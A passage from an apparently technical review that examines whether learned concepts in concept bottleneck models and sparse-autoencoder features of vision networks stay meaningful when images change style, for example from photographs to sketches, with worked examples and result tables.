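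The researchers tried adding training terms for reconstruction, contrastive learning and spreading activity evenly across the concepts. None of these, alone or combined, improved the match between learned concepts and digits, although contrastive learning did keep the network from merging digits. Sinha and colleagues use both reconstruction and contrastive learning, so neither guarantees that their concepts are meaningful.

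Giving the concepts names in advance is not enough either. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, point out that a classifier whose concepts are phrases scored by CLIP could recognise cats through vehicle phrases such as "body paint" and "doors". They cite earlier findings that even random concepts keep accuracy high once there are nearly as many of them as numbers in the image vector. Some algebra explains this. The concept scores are Cv, where v is the image vector and C is a table with one row per phrase. If C is square and its rows are independent, it has an inverse, and a final layer with the weights WC⁻¹ produces

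WC⁻¹(Cv) = Wv

This is the output of an ordinary linear classifier with weights W. The equation holds for both photographs and sketches, so the concept model would match the linear classifier's accuracy on the target domain with almost any list of words.

Researchers call this kind of problem leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information about the class that the concepts do not contain. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concept labels had no connection to the class. A bottleneck model with graded concept scores still classified accurately. When the scores could only be yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two classes.

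Even high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). Its test compares how well a simple classifier predicts the class from the learned scores and from the true concept labels. If the learned scores do better, they contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead replaces a model's concept scores with the correct values. This raised the accuracy of three models but sharply lowered that of LF-CBM, whose final layer had relied on class information in the exact size of the scores. Both tests need concept labels, so neither can be run on Office-Home or DomainNet, which lack them.

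### The concept fidelity score

Sinha and colleagues also report the concept fidelity score, which needs no concept labels. For two images of the same class, the formula is

fidelity = (concepts active in both images) / (concepts active in at least one)

Take two alarm clocks with these invented scores:

| Concept | First clock | Second clock |
|---|---|---|
| round | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| numbered | 0.6 | 0.3 |
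| glossy | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a concept counts as active above a threshold of 0.5, the first clock has "round" and "numbered" and the second has only "round", so the fidelity is 1/2. At a threshold of 0.25, the clocks share two of three active concepts and the fidelity is 2/3. At 0.05, all four concepts are active in both and the fidelity is 1. Sinha and colleagues don't state their threshold, which makes their values hard to compare with anyone else's.

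The next table shows their average scores over the target domains of each collection, alongside target accuracy. The printed fidelity tables appear to have the headings for DomainNet and Office-Home swapped, since they list an art domain under DomainNet, which has none, and a sketch domain under Office-Home, which has none. The averages here assume that the headings need swapping.

| Method | DomainNet accuracy (%) | DomainNet fidelity | Office-Home accuracy (%) | Office-Home fidelity |
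|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 58.3 | 0.29 | 65.6 | 0.25 |
| BotCL | 58.4 | 0.66 | 64.9 | 0.53 |
| Basic network | 58.3 | 0.51 | 66.1 | 0.44 |
| With prototypes | 59.9 | 0.65 | 65.6 | 0.53 |
| With prototypes and contrastive learning | 60.7 | 0.67 | 67.3 | 0.53 |

Higher accuracy does not reliably come with higher fidelity. On DomainNet, SENN and the basic network have identical accuracy in every transfer, but the basic network's fidelity is much higher, even with the headings as printed. Adding contrastive learning to the prototypes raised accuracy on both collections but hardly changed fidelity. The gap between accuracy and fidelity is widest for BotCL on digits. With MNIST as the target, its fidelity was 0.93, but its accuracy was 17% in one transfer and 38% in the other. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the identical accuracies and BotCL's digit scores are among the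 odd results discussed in the previous section.

High fidelity is not evidence of meaningful concepts either. The network with one concept per class has a fidelity of 1 for any two images of the same class that it classifies correctly. If it had S+T's average accuracy on Office-Home, 66.2%, it would classify two random images of a class correctly about 44% of the time (0.662²), so its fidelity would be at least about 0.44. That equals the basic network's score and is well above SENN's. A network in which every concept is always active would also have a fidelity of 1, even though it would give the same explanation for every image.

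The fidelity score, as Sinha and colleagues report it, also doesn't measure consistency between domains. They give one value per target domain, but none for the overlap between the concepts used for, say, a photographed clock and a sketched one. A network could use concepts 1 to 3 for every photographed clock and concepts 4 to 6 for every sketched clock. Its fidelity would then be 1 within each domain and 0 across them.

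### Closer alignment can mean lower accuracy

Sinha and colleagues do measure agreement between domains in one test, the one that varies the weight of the prototype loss. The previous section gave the averages, and the transfer from art to clipart shows a similar pattern:

| Weight of the prototype loss | Distance of clipart images from the prototypes | Accuracy on clipart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 53.3 |
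| 0.1 | 0.32 | 58.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 54.0 |

Accuracy does not measure how well the concepts agree. The last row has the best agreement, but its accuracy is 4.7 points below the middle row's and barely above that of the version with no alignment. On Office-Home, the strongest alignment gave the lowest accuracy in eleven of the twelve transfers. The middle setting gave the highest in every transfer except art to product, where it reached 73.7%, compared with 74.1% with the prototype loss switched off.

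Concept scores can lie almost exactly on the right prototype, yet 46% of the images get the wrong class. This could happen if the prototypes of different classes had also moved close together. A distance of 0.01 is small if the prototypes for "alarm clock" and "telephone" are 1 apart, but not if they are 0.01 apart. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a representation turns every image into the same constant, so the two domains match perfectly but no classifier can tell the classes apart. Or the distances may come from training images, whose labels pulled their scores towards the right prototype, while the accuracy comes from new images. Sinha and colleagues report neither the distances between prototypes nor which target images they measured, so their results can't show whether either explanation is right.

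### How much accuracy varies anyway

Accuracy on a new domain can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the method under test. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, trained a ResNet-50 on three domains of PACS and tested it on the fourth, using no target images for training or for choosing between models. Across many checkpoints, the saved states of a network during training, source error stayed between about 2% and 5%, while target error ranged from about 2% to 34%.

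Much of this range comes from the choice of held-out domain, since errors were near 3% on photographs and between 15% and 30% on sketches. But checkpoints with the same source error differed by about 20 points on the same held-out domain. A developer who sees only the source error has little basis for choosing between them, and an unlucky choice could lower accuracy by far more than the point or so that training for shared concepts added in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

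The comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty in those experiments. The checkpoints come from a different method, and some may be ones that no developer would keep. Sinha and colleagues also had labelled target images, which should make training more predictable. Repeated runs are a fairer guide to that uncertainty. For the 15 methods that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim list on Office-Home, the reported variation over three runs ranges from 0.1 to 2.9 points for a single target domain. On the PACS sketches, it ranges from 0.4 to 4.2 points.

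A gain of one point in a single transfer could therefore easily be chance. An average over twelve transfers is more reliable. If chance changed each result by about 1.5 points, independently of the others, it would change the average by only about 0.4 points (1.5/√12), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the average gain of 1.1 points on Office-Home. However, averaging does not remove errors that all the transfers share, such as a baseline with poorly chosen settings, and the previous section gave reasons to suspect such an error. Even without shared errors, the gain would show only that the training helped classification.

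### What low accuracy can reveal

Low accuracy on the target domain means that some step between the image and the class has failed, but the concepts may still be good. Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated this with a biased version of the odd-or-even task. They trained on pairs of two odd digits, two even digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, then tested on the missing combination, an even digit followed by an odd one.

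| Labels used in addition to odd or even | F1 on familiar combinations | F1 on the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| the value of each digit | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| the value of each digit, also used to train the final layer directly | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A simple shortcut would explain the first row. The model could score each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference is 0 when both digits are odd or both are even, and 1 when an odd digit is followed by an even one, which is enough to classify all the training pairs. When an even digit is followed by an odd one, the difference is −1, which never occurred in training.

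In the second row, the network had learned from labels for every digit and reads each digit separately, so its concepts already covered every digit in the new combination. The fault was most likely in the final layer. Someone who judged the concepts only by the score of 0.40 might have rejected good ones.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report a similar case with coloured digits. The class is whether the digit is below 5, and in the two source domains its colour matches the class most of the time. In the target domain, the match is reversed for about 90% of images. Ordinary training gave 10.0% accuracy there, about what a classifier that looks only at colour would get. Red and green looked the same in all three domains, so the concept of colour stayed the same and only its connection to the class changed.

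Target accuracy is therefore useful as a warning. If it falls sharply on clipart, the classifier needs attention before anyone relies on it. Developers need concept labels for the new domain to find out whether the concepts caused the fall. Researchers had these labels when they tested CUDA, the method from *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

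## What happens when the concepts themselves are checked on the new domain?

In *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an ordinary concept bottleneck model got 94% of its concept labels right on a new domain but still misclassified a quarter of the images. The paper also tests CUDA, which learns from concept labels in the source domain, by scoring it on concept labels in the target domain. The tests changed the background of bird pictures, the style of digits and the skin tone of patients, but none moved from photographs to drawings.

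### How CUDA learns concepts for two domains

CUDA trains on source images with class and concept labels, and on target images with no labels at all. Its concept encoder starts from a pretrained ResNet. For each concept, the encoder computes one vector for "present" (v⁺), one for "absent" (v⁻) and the probability ĉ that the concept is present. It then mixes the two vectors:

v = ĉv⁺ + (1 − ĉ)v⁻

This design comes from concept embedding models, which use vectors because a single number per concept often holds too little information for accurate classification. A label predictor computes the class from all the concept vectors. A third network, the discriminator, uses the same vectors to predict which domain the image came from.

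Training alternates between two steps. First the discriminator learns to tell the domains apart. Then the encoder and the label predictor learn to minimise

class loss + λ₁ × concept loss − λ₂ × min(domain loss, τ)

The domain loss measures the discriminator's mistakes. It is subtracted in the encoder's total loss, so the total falls when the encoder's vectors make the domains harder to tell apart. DANN, the method from the previous section, works similarly but has no concepts and no cap τ.

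Without the cap, training would push the vectors towards identical distributions in both domains, but real concept frequencies differ. In the researchers' example, birds whose main colour is brown make up 19% of the source and 17% of the target. An encoder that equalised these shares would have to mislabel some birds. With the cap, the encoder gains nothing from raising the domain loss above τ, so small differences can remain.

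A discriminator that can only guess has a domain loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The best encoder leaves a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most ln 2 − τ between the domains. The paper's theory gives this as the exact value, but an encoder with a smaller divergence also reaches the cap τ. For the Waterbirds-2 test, τ was 0.5, which permits a divergence of 0.193, or 0.28 bits. That is almost as large as the difference in "red" between photographs and sketches in the earlier example.

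In five of the nine experiments, τ was 0.7, which is above ln 2. The best possible discriminator never has an average loss that high, so the cap probably did little in those experiments.

### A bound with a term for concept mistakes

CUDA's developers also extended the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to concept vectors. For problems with two classes, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S*(h) + ½d + η + R × E_S‖ĉ − c‖

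- ε_S*(h) is the source error of the label predictor h when the correct concept labels c replace the predicted probabilities ĉ.
- ε_T(h), d and η (earlier called λ) mean the same as in the original bound, but for these corrected source vectors and the target vectors instead of images.
- The last term is the average size of the concept mistakes on source images, multiplied by a constant R.

An error in a concept's predicted probability moves the concept's vector by (ĉ − c)(v⁺ − v⁻). For example, if the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 when the right value is 1, the vector lies a fifth of the way from the "present" vector to the "absent" vector. The proof assumes that the predictor's output changes at most in proportion to such movements, so R is large if the predictor is sensitive to them or if the two vectors are far apart.

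The new term covers mistakes in the source only, so the concepts can still be wrong in the target when its value is low. The new bound also doesn't prove that better concepts reduce the target error, because the original bound holds for the same vectors without this term. The new bound is loose, too. If each of 112 concepts is off by 0.1, the size of the mistakes is 0.1 × √112, or about 1.06, and the bound exceeds 100% unless R is below 1.

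### Concept scores and class scores

The bird tests use Waterbirds, a collection of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the source domain, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, and the target domain reverses this pairing. In Waterbirds-2, the classifier only has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Waterbirds-200 uses the same images but has 200 classes, one for each species. Waterbirds-CUB takes its source images from CUB, the collection of bird photographs also used in CUB-Painting.

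The digit tests use 11 concepts such as "ring", "arc" and "top line". MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. All scores in the table are for the target domain.

| Transfer | Ordinary bottleneck: concept accuracy (%) | Ordinary bottleneck: class accuracy (%) | CUDA: concept accuracy (%) | CUDA: class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | 93.6 | 74.8 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
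| Waterbirds-200 | 93.5 | 63.9 | 95.2 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds-CUB | 93.4 | 63.9 | 94.6 | 74.7 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 86.3 | 49.7 | 98.5 | 95.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 89.6 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 82.5 |
| MNIST to USPS | 90.7 | 61.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 |

On digits, the class and concept scores rise together, but they may be measuring nearly the same thing. The concepts describe the standard shape of each digit, so a model that recognises an 8 can predict the concepts of an 8 without detecting any rings. For both models in all three transfers, the concept error is between 24% and 31% of the class error, or about three wrong concepts out of 11 for every misread digit. We would expect a steady ratio like this if the models were predicting the concepts of whichever digit they classified the image as.

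On Waterbirds-2, by contrast, CUDA's concept accuracy is only one point higher than the ordinary bottleneck's, but its class accuracy (landbird or waterbird) is 18 points higher.

The skin images show why accuracy alone is a poor measure when most concepts are absent. They have labels for 48 concepts that two dermatologists selected. In the three transfers between skin tones, the ordinary bottleneck had a concept accuracy of 92% to 94%, but an F1 score of only 52% to 56%. For the label "present",

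F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 concept labels are "present". A model that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of 94.0% and an F1 of 0 for "present". A model that finds 30 of the 60 and wrongly adds 25 others has almost the same accuracy, 94.5%, but an F1 of 60/115, or 52%. Some researchers average the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". The model that always answers "absent" would then score about 48%, so an average in the fifties would be even less impressive than an F1 in the fifties for "present" alone.

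The class scores on skin images need similar caution. The ordinary bottleneck scored 72.37%, 78.82% and 70.49%, with no variation between repeated runs. Trained networks normally vary a little, so this one probably gave every image the most common class. CUDA scored about two to six points higher.

High concept accuracy on birds can also be misleading. CUB has one annotator's labels for each photograph, but most researchers use a cleaned version in which all images of a species share the same labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can score 100% on the cleaned labels by recognising the species and looking up its concepts. It also finds that the two versions agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. They may differ when, for example, a photograph hides the bird's legs or shows a female whose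 plumage differs from the male's. If CUDA's developers used the cleaned labels, a model that predicted only what each photograph shows would score about 82%, and scores of 93% to 95% would mean that the models inferred some concepts from the species.

### Does leakage explain the Waterbirds result?

One possible explanation for the bottleneck's errors on Waterbirds-2 is the leakage of class information into concept scores described in the previous section. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from inter-concept leakage, in which one concept's representation reveals something about another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its concept "young".

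Ordinary concept training does not prevent this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each part of the representation to predict its concept, but allows it to store anything else as well. They propose penalizing any information in that part beyond its concept.

An invented example shows how leakage can leave concept accuracy unchanged. Suppose that water in the background raises each of 100 concept scores by 0.02, and that each score has a weight of 1 for "waterbird". A score of 0.30 becomes 0.32, which still means "absent", so concept accuracy may not change. But the total for "waterbird" rises by 2, as much as if two more concepts were fully present. In the Waterbirds source, the background matches the class in every image, so using this signal would help a final layer fit the training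 data. In the target, the same signal would point to the wrong class.

When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a model's features to small patches of the image, the accuracy with which another classifier could identify species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the species information in the scores had therefore come from a wider area than a single beak or wing. A classifier given the true concept labels for each image reached only 37.5%, so concept models, which usually reach 70% or more on CUB, must rely partly on other information. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as the exact shade of a wing, which a yes-or-no label can't express.

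Concept embedding models appear to leak more than ordinary bottlenecks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than their true values do, finding 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that embedding models depend heavily on leakage for their accuracy, and that stronger concept training moves the leaked information from the probabilities into the vectors. The embedding model's class accuracy was lower than the ordinary bottleneck's on Waterbirds-2 (70.3% against 74.8%), as expected if it leaks more, but higher on Waterbirds-CUB (66.5% against 63.9%).

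CUDA uses the same kind of vectors, but a simplified case suggests that it did so well on Waterbirds-2 because its concept labels describe birds. Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common. Vectors that describe only the background would classify the source perfectly and have the same distribution in both domains, and so would vectors that describe only the bird. On the target, the background vectors would get every class wrong, while the bird vectors would get every class right. Training against the discriminator would not favor either kind, but training on the concept labels would favor the bird vectors.

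The scores of adaptation methods that don't use concepts support this explanation. On Waterbirds-2, the five that CUDA's developers tested scored between 43.5% and 56.0%, close to chance. On Waterbirds-200, which has the same images, all five scored between 64.9% and 79.9%. Choosing among 200 species should be harder than choosing between two groups, but the background can't identify a species, so these networks had to learn about the bird. The real collection may not match the simplified case exactly, since its two groups may differ in size.

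Leakage is still not proven, because the ordinary bottleneck gets about seven of the usual 112 concepts wrong per image, and these could be the ones that best separate ducks from sparrows. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that could help decide. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, which makes them as uninformative as the labels in the earlier test on artificial data. If a model trained on the shuffled labels still classifies accurately, it must leak. On Waterbirds-2, such a model could use the background to classify source images accurately and then fail on the target.

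### Correcting the concepts by hand

Concept models also allow intervention, in which a person corrects wrong concept scores and the model recomputes the class. If the concepts work as intended, the class prediction should improve. But intervention can't help when the class is wrong even though the concept scores are right, as with the sketched apple.

The CUDA paper describes a test on the Waterbirds collections in which growing shares of the predicted concepts were replaced with the correct ones. It reports that CUDA had higher class accuracy than the other concept models at every share. CUDA was already ahead before any corrections, by 18 points over the ordinary bottleneck on Waterbirds-2, so its lead doesn't show that each correction helped it more than it helped the other models.

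Corrections can fail in models that represent concepts as vectors. Setting ĉ to 1 turns a concept's vector into v⁺, but the network computed v⁺ from the image, so it may still contain the misleading background. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by adding specks of noise to images. Even with every concept corrected, a concept embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. An ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both, because full correction replaces all of its scores with fixed values.

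The paper's own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a second one that depends on the image. It multiplies the second vector by 1 − H(ĉ), where ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy in bits. About 92% of the image-dependent vector remains at a probability of 0.99, about 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This is meant to reduce the vector's influence on unfamiliar images, where concept predictions are expected to be less certain and the extra information is most likely to mislead.

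The researchers also used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background is linked to the species during training. For the test, they removed this link and corrected every concept on a reduced list. MixCEM then scored more than 10 points higher than IntCEM, an embedding model designed for intervention. Without corrections, MixCEM protected only modestly against image changes. When the models used a quarter of the usual bird concepts, adding noise to 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy from above 74% to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the standard embedding model.

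Correcting only some concept scores can also lead an ordinary bottleneck to predict the wrong class. Almudévar and colleagues note that changing a leaky score changes everything it encodes. If the "red beak" score also encodes information about water, a person who raises it after looking at the beak may also push the prediction towards "waterbird".

### Where other methods do better, and the case of CONDA

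GH++, a method without concepts, beat CUDA by four to five points in two of the three bird tests, scoring 79.9% on Waterbirds-200 and 79.5% on Waterbirds-CUB. CUDA has the higher average over the three tests only because GH++ scored 45.7% on Waterbirds-2. The CUDA paper suggests that GH++ benefits from balancing classification against alignment, which may matter more with many classes. Concept labels seem most useful for accuracy when the class labels alone don't force a network to rely on the right object.

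Some of the comparison methods also look weak. From MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN scored 37.6%, 12 points below the ordinary bottleneck without any adaptation. CUDA's large lead in that transfer may therefore be partly due to poor tuning of the other methods.

The results for CONDA, the method of Choi and colleagues, are the hardest to reconcile. CONDA adapts a trained bottleneck in three steps, one for each failure in their scheme. It shifts the concept vectors until the scores resemble those of the source, refits the final layer, and adds new concepts. Instead of class labels, it uses the more confident of two predictions, one from zero-shot CLIP and one from a linear classifier trained on the source.

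In Choi and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, CONDA raised class accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7% for one bottleneck and from 46.2% to 62.7% for another. Zero-shot CLIP, which supplied labels for CONDA, scored 61.1%, so CONDA mainly brought the bottlenecks up to CLIP's level. In some cases CONDA lowered accuracy, such as from 89.8% to 85.1% for a bottleneck with learned concepts on corrupted CIFAR10 images. When the background changed, refitting only the final layer did about as well as all three steps, while shifting the concept vectors had little effect. This fits the result on Waterbirds-2, where the predicted concepts were mostly right but the predicted classes were not. Choi and colleagues measured only class accuracy, so they could not check the concepts directly.

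In tests by CUDA's developers, CONDA raised accuracy on Waterbirds-2 from 53.1% to 70.2% but lowered it on Waterbirds-200 from 29.0% to 0.8%. On MNIST, CONDA scored 9.80% in every run. Zeros make up 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so CONDA had almost certainly started labeling every digit as zero. Its 17.89% accuracy on USPS also matches the share of zeros there, 359 of 2,007.

Bad guesses from CLIP are a likely cause. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 12% to 13% on the digits and 2% on Waterbirds-200, so many of the labels that CONDA learned from would have been wrong. Bad guesses don't explain the results on skin images, where zero-shot CLIP scored about 70% and CONDA only 13% to 15%. The skin results may also contain an error, since zero-shot CLIP, CONDA and the bottleneck it started from each scored the same on two transfers with different target images. These failures show that CONDA depends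 on good guesses, but they are weak evidence against adapting concepts after deployment.

### Concept labels beyond backgrounds and digits

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of moving concepts between kinds of images in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used artificial images of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. Using image features from a frozen network, they learned the concepts from four different sets of images and tested each version on images with a single object. "Trained rule" means that the final layer learned to map concepts to classes, and "correct rule" means that the researchers supplied the correct mapping.

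| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images (%) | Concept accuracy on the test task (%) | Class accuracy, trained rule (%) | Class accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
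| Abstract patterns | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |

The last row is the clearest case so far of concepts failing to transfer without the failure showing in class accuracy. The "striped" concept, learned from abstract patterns, no longer reliably identified stripes on objects. The trained final layer still classified every image correctly, but a rule that relied on the concepts' named meanings was usually wrong.

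Concept accuracy can also make concepts look worse than they are. In the second row it is only 70%, but the correct rule gives 99% class accuracy, and the learned concept directions nearly match the correct ones. The scores had probably all shifted up or down, so the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. A developer could fix this by moving the cut-off, without retraining the concept.

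Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the image sets apart. Concept accuracy fell more between sets that the classifier could separate more easily, with a correlation above 0.9. Developers could run this check on unlabelled sketches before relying on concepts learned from photographs. It would show whether concept accuracy was likely to fall, but not which concepts had changed.

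Concept labels from an image-text model can also contain systematic errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water. A network learns these errors, whereas random ones average out during training. When the researchers randomly corrupted 25% of the training labels, the learned concepts were still 98% accurate on the task. When the labels came from CLIP, the concepts were only 56% accurate. The task also used simple shapes on white backgrounds, which, like many drawings, differ from the natural images that such models are mostly trained on.

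There is little evidence for real drawings and paintings. Zeng and colleagues note that every image in CUB-Painting has a list of attributes, but they report only class accuracies for it. If the paintings share one list per species, as in the cleaned CUB labels, testing the concepts would also require new labels for what each painting shows. The closest study is *Unsupervised Domain Attention Adaptation Network for Caricature Attribute Recognition* (2020), which introduced WebCariA, a collection of caricatures with labels for facial attributes. Its method learns from labelled photographs of faces and generates images halfway between photographs and caricatures to bridge the two styles. The attributes are the network's final output, so the study tests whether it can recognise them in caricatures, but not whether they contribute to a class prediction in the same way in both styles.

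## Do features found inside pretrained vision models respond to the same things in every style?

Some features inside pretrained networks respond to both photographs and drawings of the same thing, but the clearest examples are hand-picked. Broader measurements show only partial transfer between styles. Networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 learn without concept labels, so researchers first have to extract the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

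### How a sparse autoencoder works

A vision transformer, the kind of network in most recent versions of CLIP and DINOv2, cuts an image into a grid of patches. At each layer it computes one vector of activations for every patch and one more for the whole image. A single number in such a vector often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

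z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the feature scores, ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the scores, and it keeps most scores at zero.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and three features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The vector equals both 3A + 4B and 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first sum and 5λ for the second, so training favours 5C, which has only one active feature. Some autoencoders enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the k highest scores. If k is 1 and each score is the inner product of the vector and the feature's direction, A, B and C score 3, 4 and 5, so only C stays active.

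Suppose (3, 4) came from a photographed clock and people named C "round". If a sketched clock produces (3.2, 3.6), the scores for A, B and C are 3.2, 3.6 and 4.8, so C is still active. If it produces (4, 1), the scores are 4, 1 and 3.2, so A is active instead. The "round" feature would then fail to activate for a round clock because the style changed.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built one for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. It has 49,152 features for vectors of 768 numbers, and about 149 of those features are active at a time.

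Sinha and colleagues trained concepts and classes together, using losses that encourage concepts to be similar across two domains. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and needs no class labels. Its loss does not encourage features to respond to the same things in different styles, so if a feature responds to both photographed and drawn clocks, the network probably already represented them similarly.

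The autoencoder's loss also doesn't depend on whether a feature affects classification. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature's score and running the rest of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) lowered a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

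### Features that respond to photographs, drawings and text

The best-known examples of neurons that respond to the same subject in different styles predate this use of sparse autoencoders. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described single neurons in CLIP that responded to photographs, drawings and written names of one subject. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

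Using a sparse autoencoder, Stevens and colleagues found a similar feature in CLIP that was active on photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, and also on cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in an autoencoder for DINOv2 did not respond reliably to the same images. The researchers suggest that CLIP learned to group these images from language, since a caption may say "crash" for both a news photograph and a cartoon. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions.

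This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers chose the examples by hand and do not report how often CLIP's features respond to both styles. DINOv2 might also represent a crash with a combination of features, which a search for the single closest feature would miss.

Lim and colleagues compared two pictures of hens that differed in style or background. Both activated a "hen" feature in the patches that showed the bird, while features such as "yellow" and "net" were active in only one picture. This suggests that CLIP can represent a subject separately from its style, but the evidence is again a single chosen pair. Other features, such as "blue", "tooth" and "Christmas", responded to both pictures and written words.

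Answering this properly would require measuring how often a feature identified on photographs is also active on drawings of the same thing. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 features in one late layer of DINOv2 that each matched a whole group of ImageNet classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same classes, so researchers could check, without labelling any new images, whether the whale feature responds to sketched whales.

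### Do sparse features classify drawings better?

Olson and colleagues tested accuracy instead. They ran ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs through three networks and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They fitted one linear classifier to the original activation vectors and another to the sparse feature scores, again using only photographs. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the original vectors, then with the sparse features. The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch and the renditions from ImageNet-R.

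| Network | Photographs (%) | Sketches (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23 / 83.84 | 62.18 / 63.38 | 75.15 / 66.31 |
| CLIP | 79.67 / 81.85 | 53.50 / 53.83 | 57.54 / 55.77 |
| ResNet | 80.14 / 78.28 | 28.75 / 25.37 | 27.34 / 23.21 |

In the paper's own tests, sparse features mostly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar images, although the paper concludes that they improve generalization to such images. On sketches, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for DINOv2 and 0.3 points for CLIP. On renditions, it fell for DINOv2 (by 8.8 points), CLIP and ResNet. Averaged over these two test sets and two sets of unfamiliar photographs, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.7% for DINOv2, from 55.8% to 55.4% for CLIP and from 32.4% to 29.4% for ResNet.

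The gain on sketches is also less certain than the loss on renditions. Olson and colleagues say that they were unable to tune the linear classifiers extensively and that tuning might raise the scores of the original vectors. Higher scores for those vectors could easily erase the one-point gain on sketches but would widen the nine-point loss on renditions.

The researchers attribute ResNet's losses to its training on ImageNet alone, which may have left it with features that work only on ImageNet photographs. This can't explain the losses for DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained on far more varied images. When the researchers switched off the sparsity penalty, the results resembled those of the original vectors, so the changes seem to come from sparsity rather than the larger number of features.

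One possible cause is that an autoencoder trained only on photographs has no direction for some distinctive properties of renditions, such as the surface of a sculpture, and loses them when it reconstructs the vector. But sketches also differ greatly from photographs, and DINOv2's accuracy on them rose. Comparing the reconstruction error on sketches and renditions would test this idea, but the researchers measured it on other collections, including wildlife photographs and textures.

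Even a clear accuracy gain on both sketches and renditions would not show that individual features respond to the same things in every style, because accuracy depends on thousands of feature scores together.

### Does adaptation create new concepts?

Developers often adapt CLIP to a new task with a few labelled images. Lim and colleagues asked whether this gives CLIP new concepts or changes how existing ones count towards the classes. They studied MaPLe, a method that adds trainable vectors to the inputs of CLIP's image and text networks and keeps CLIP's own weights fixed. They could therefore use the same autoencoder before and after adaptation.

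They first checked that the features matter for classification. Replacing CLIP's activations with the rebuilt ones lowered its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing each class's most active features reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features had little effect.

For eleven collections, they counted the features that were highly active for each class before and after adaptation. The table shows per-class averages for four of these collections, using the classes MaPLe trained on.

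| Collection | Features active before and after | Features active only before | Features active only after | Accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85 / 87.26 |
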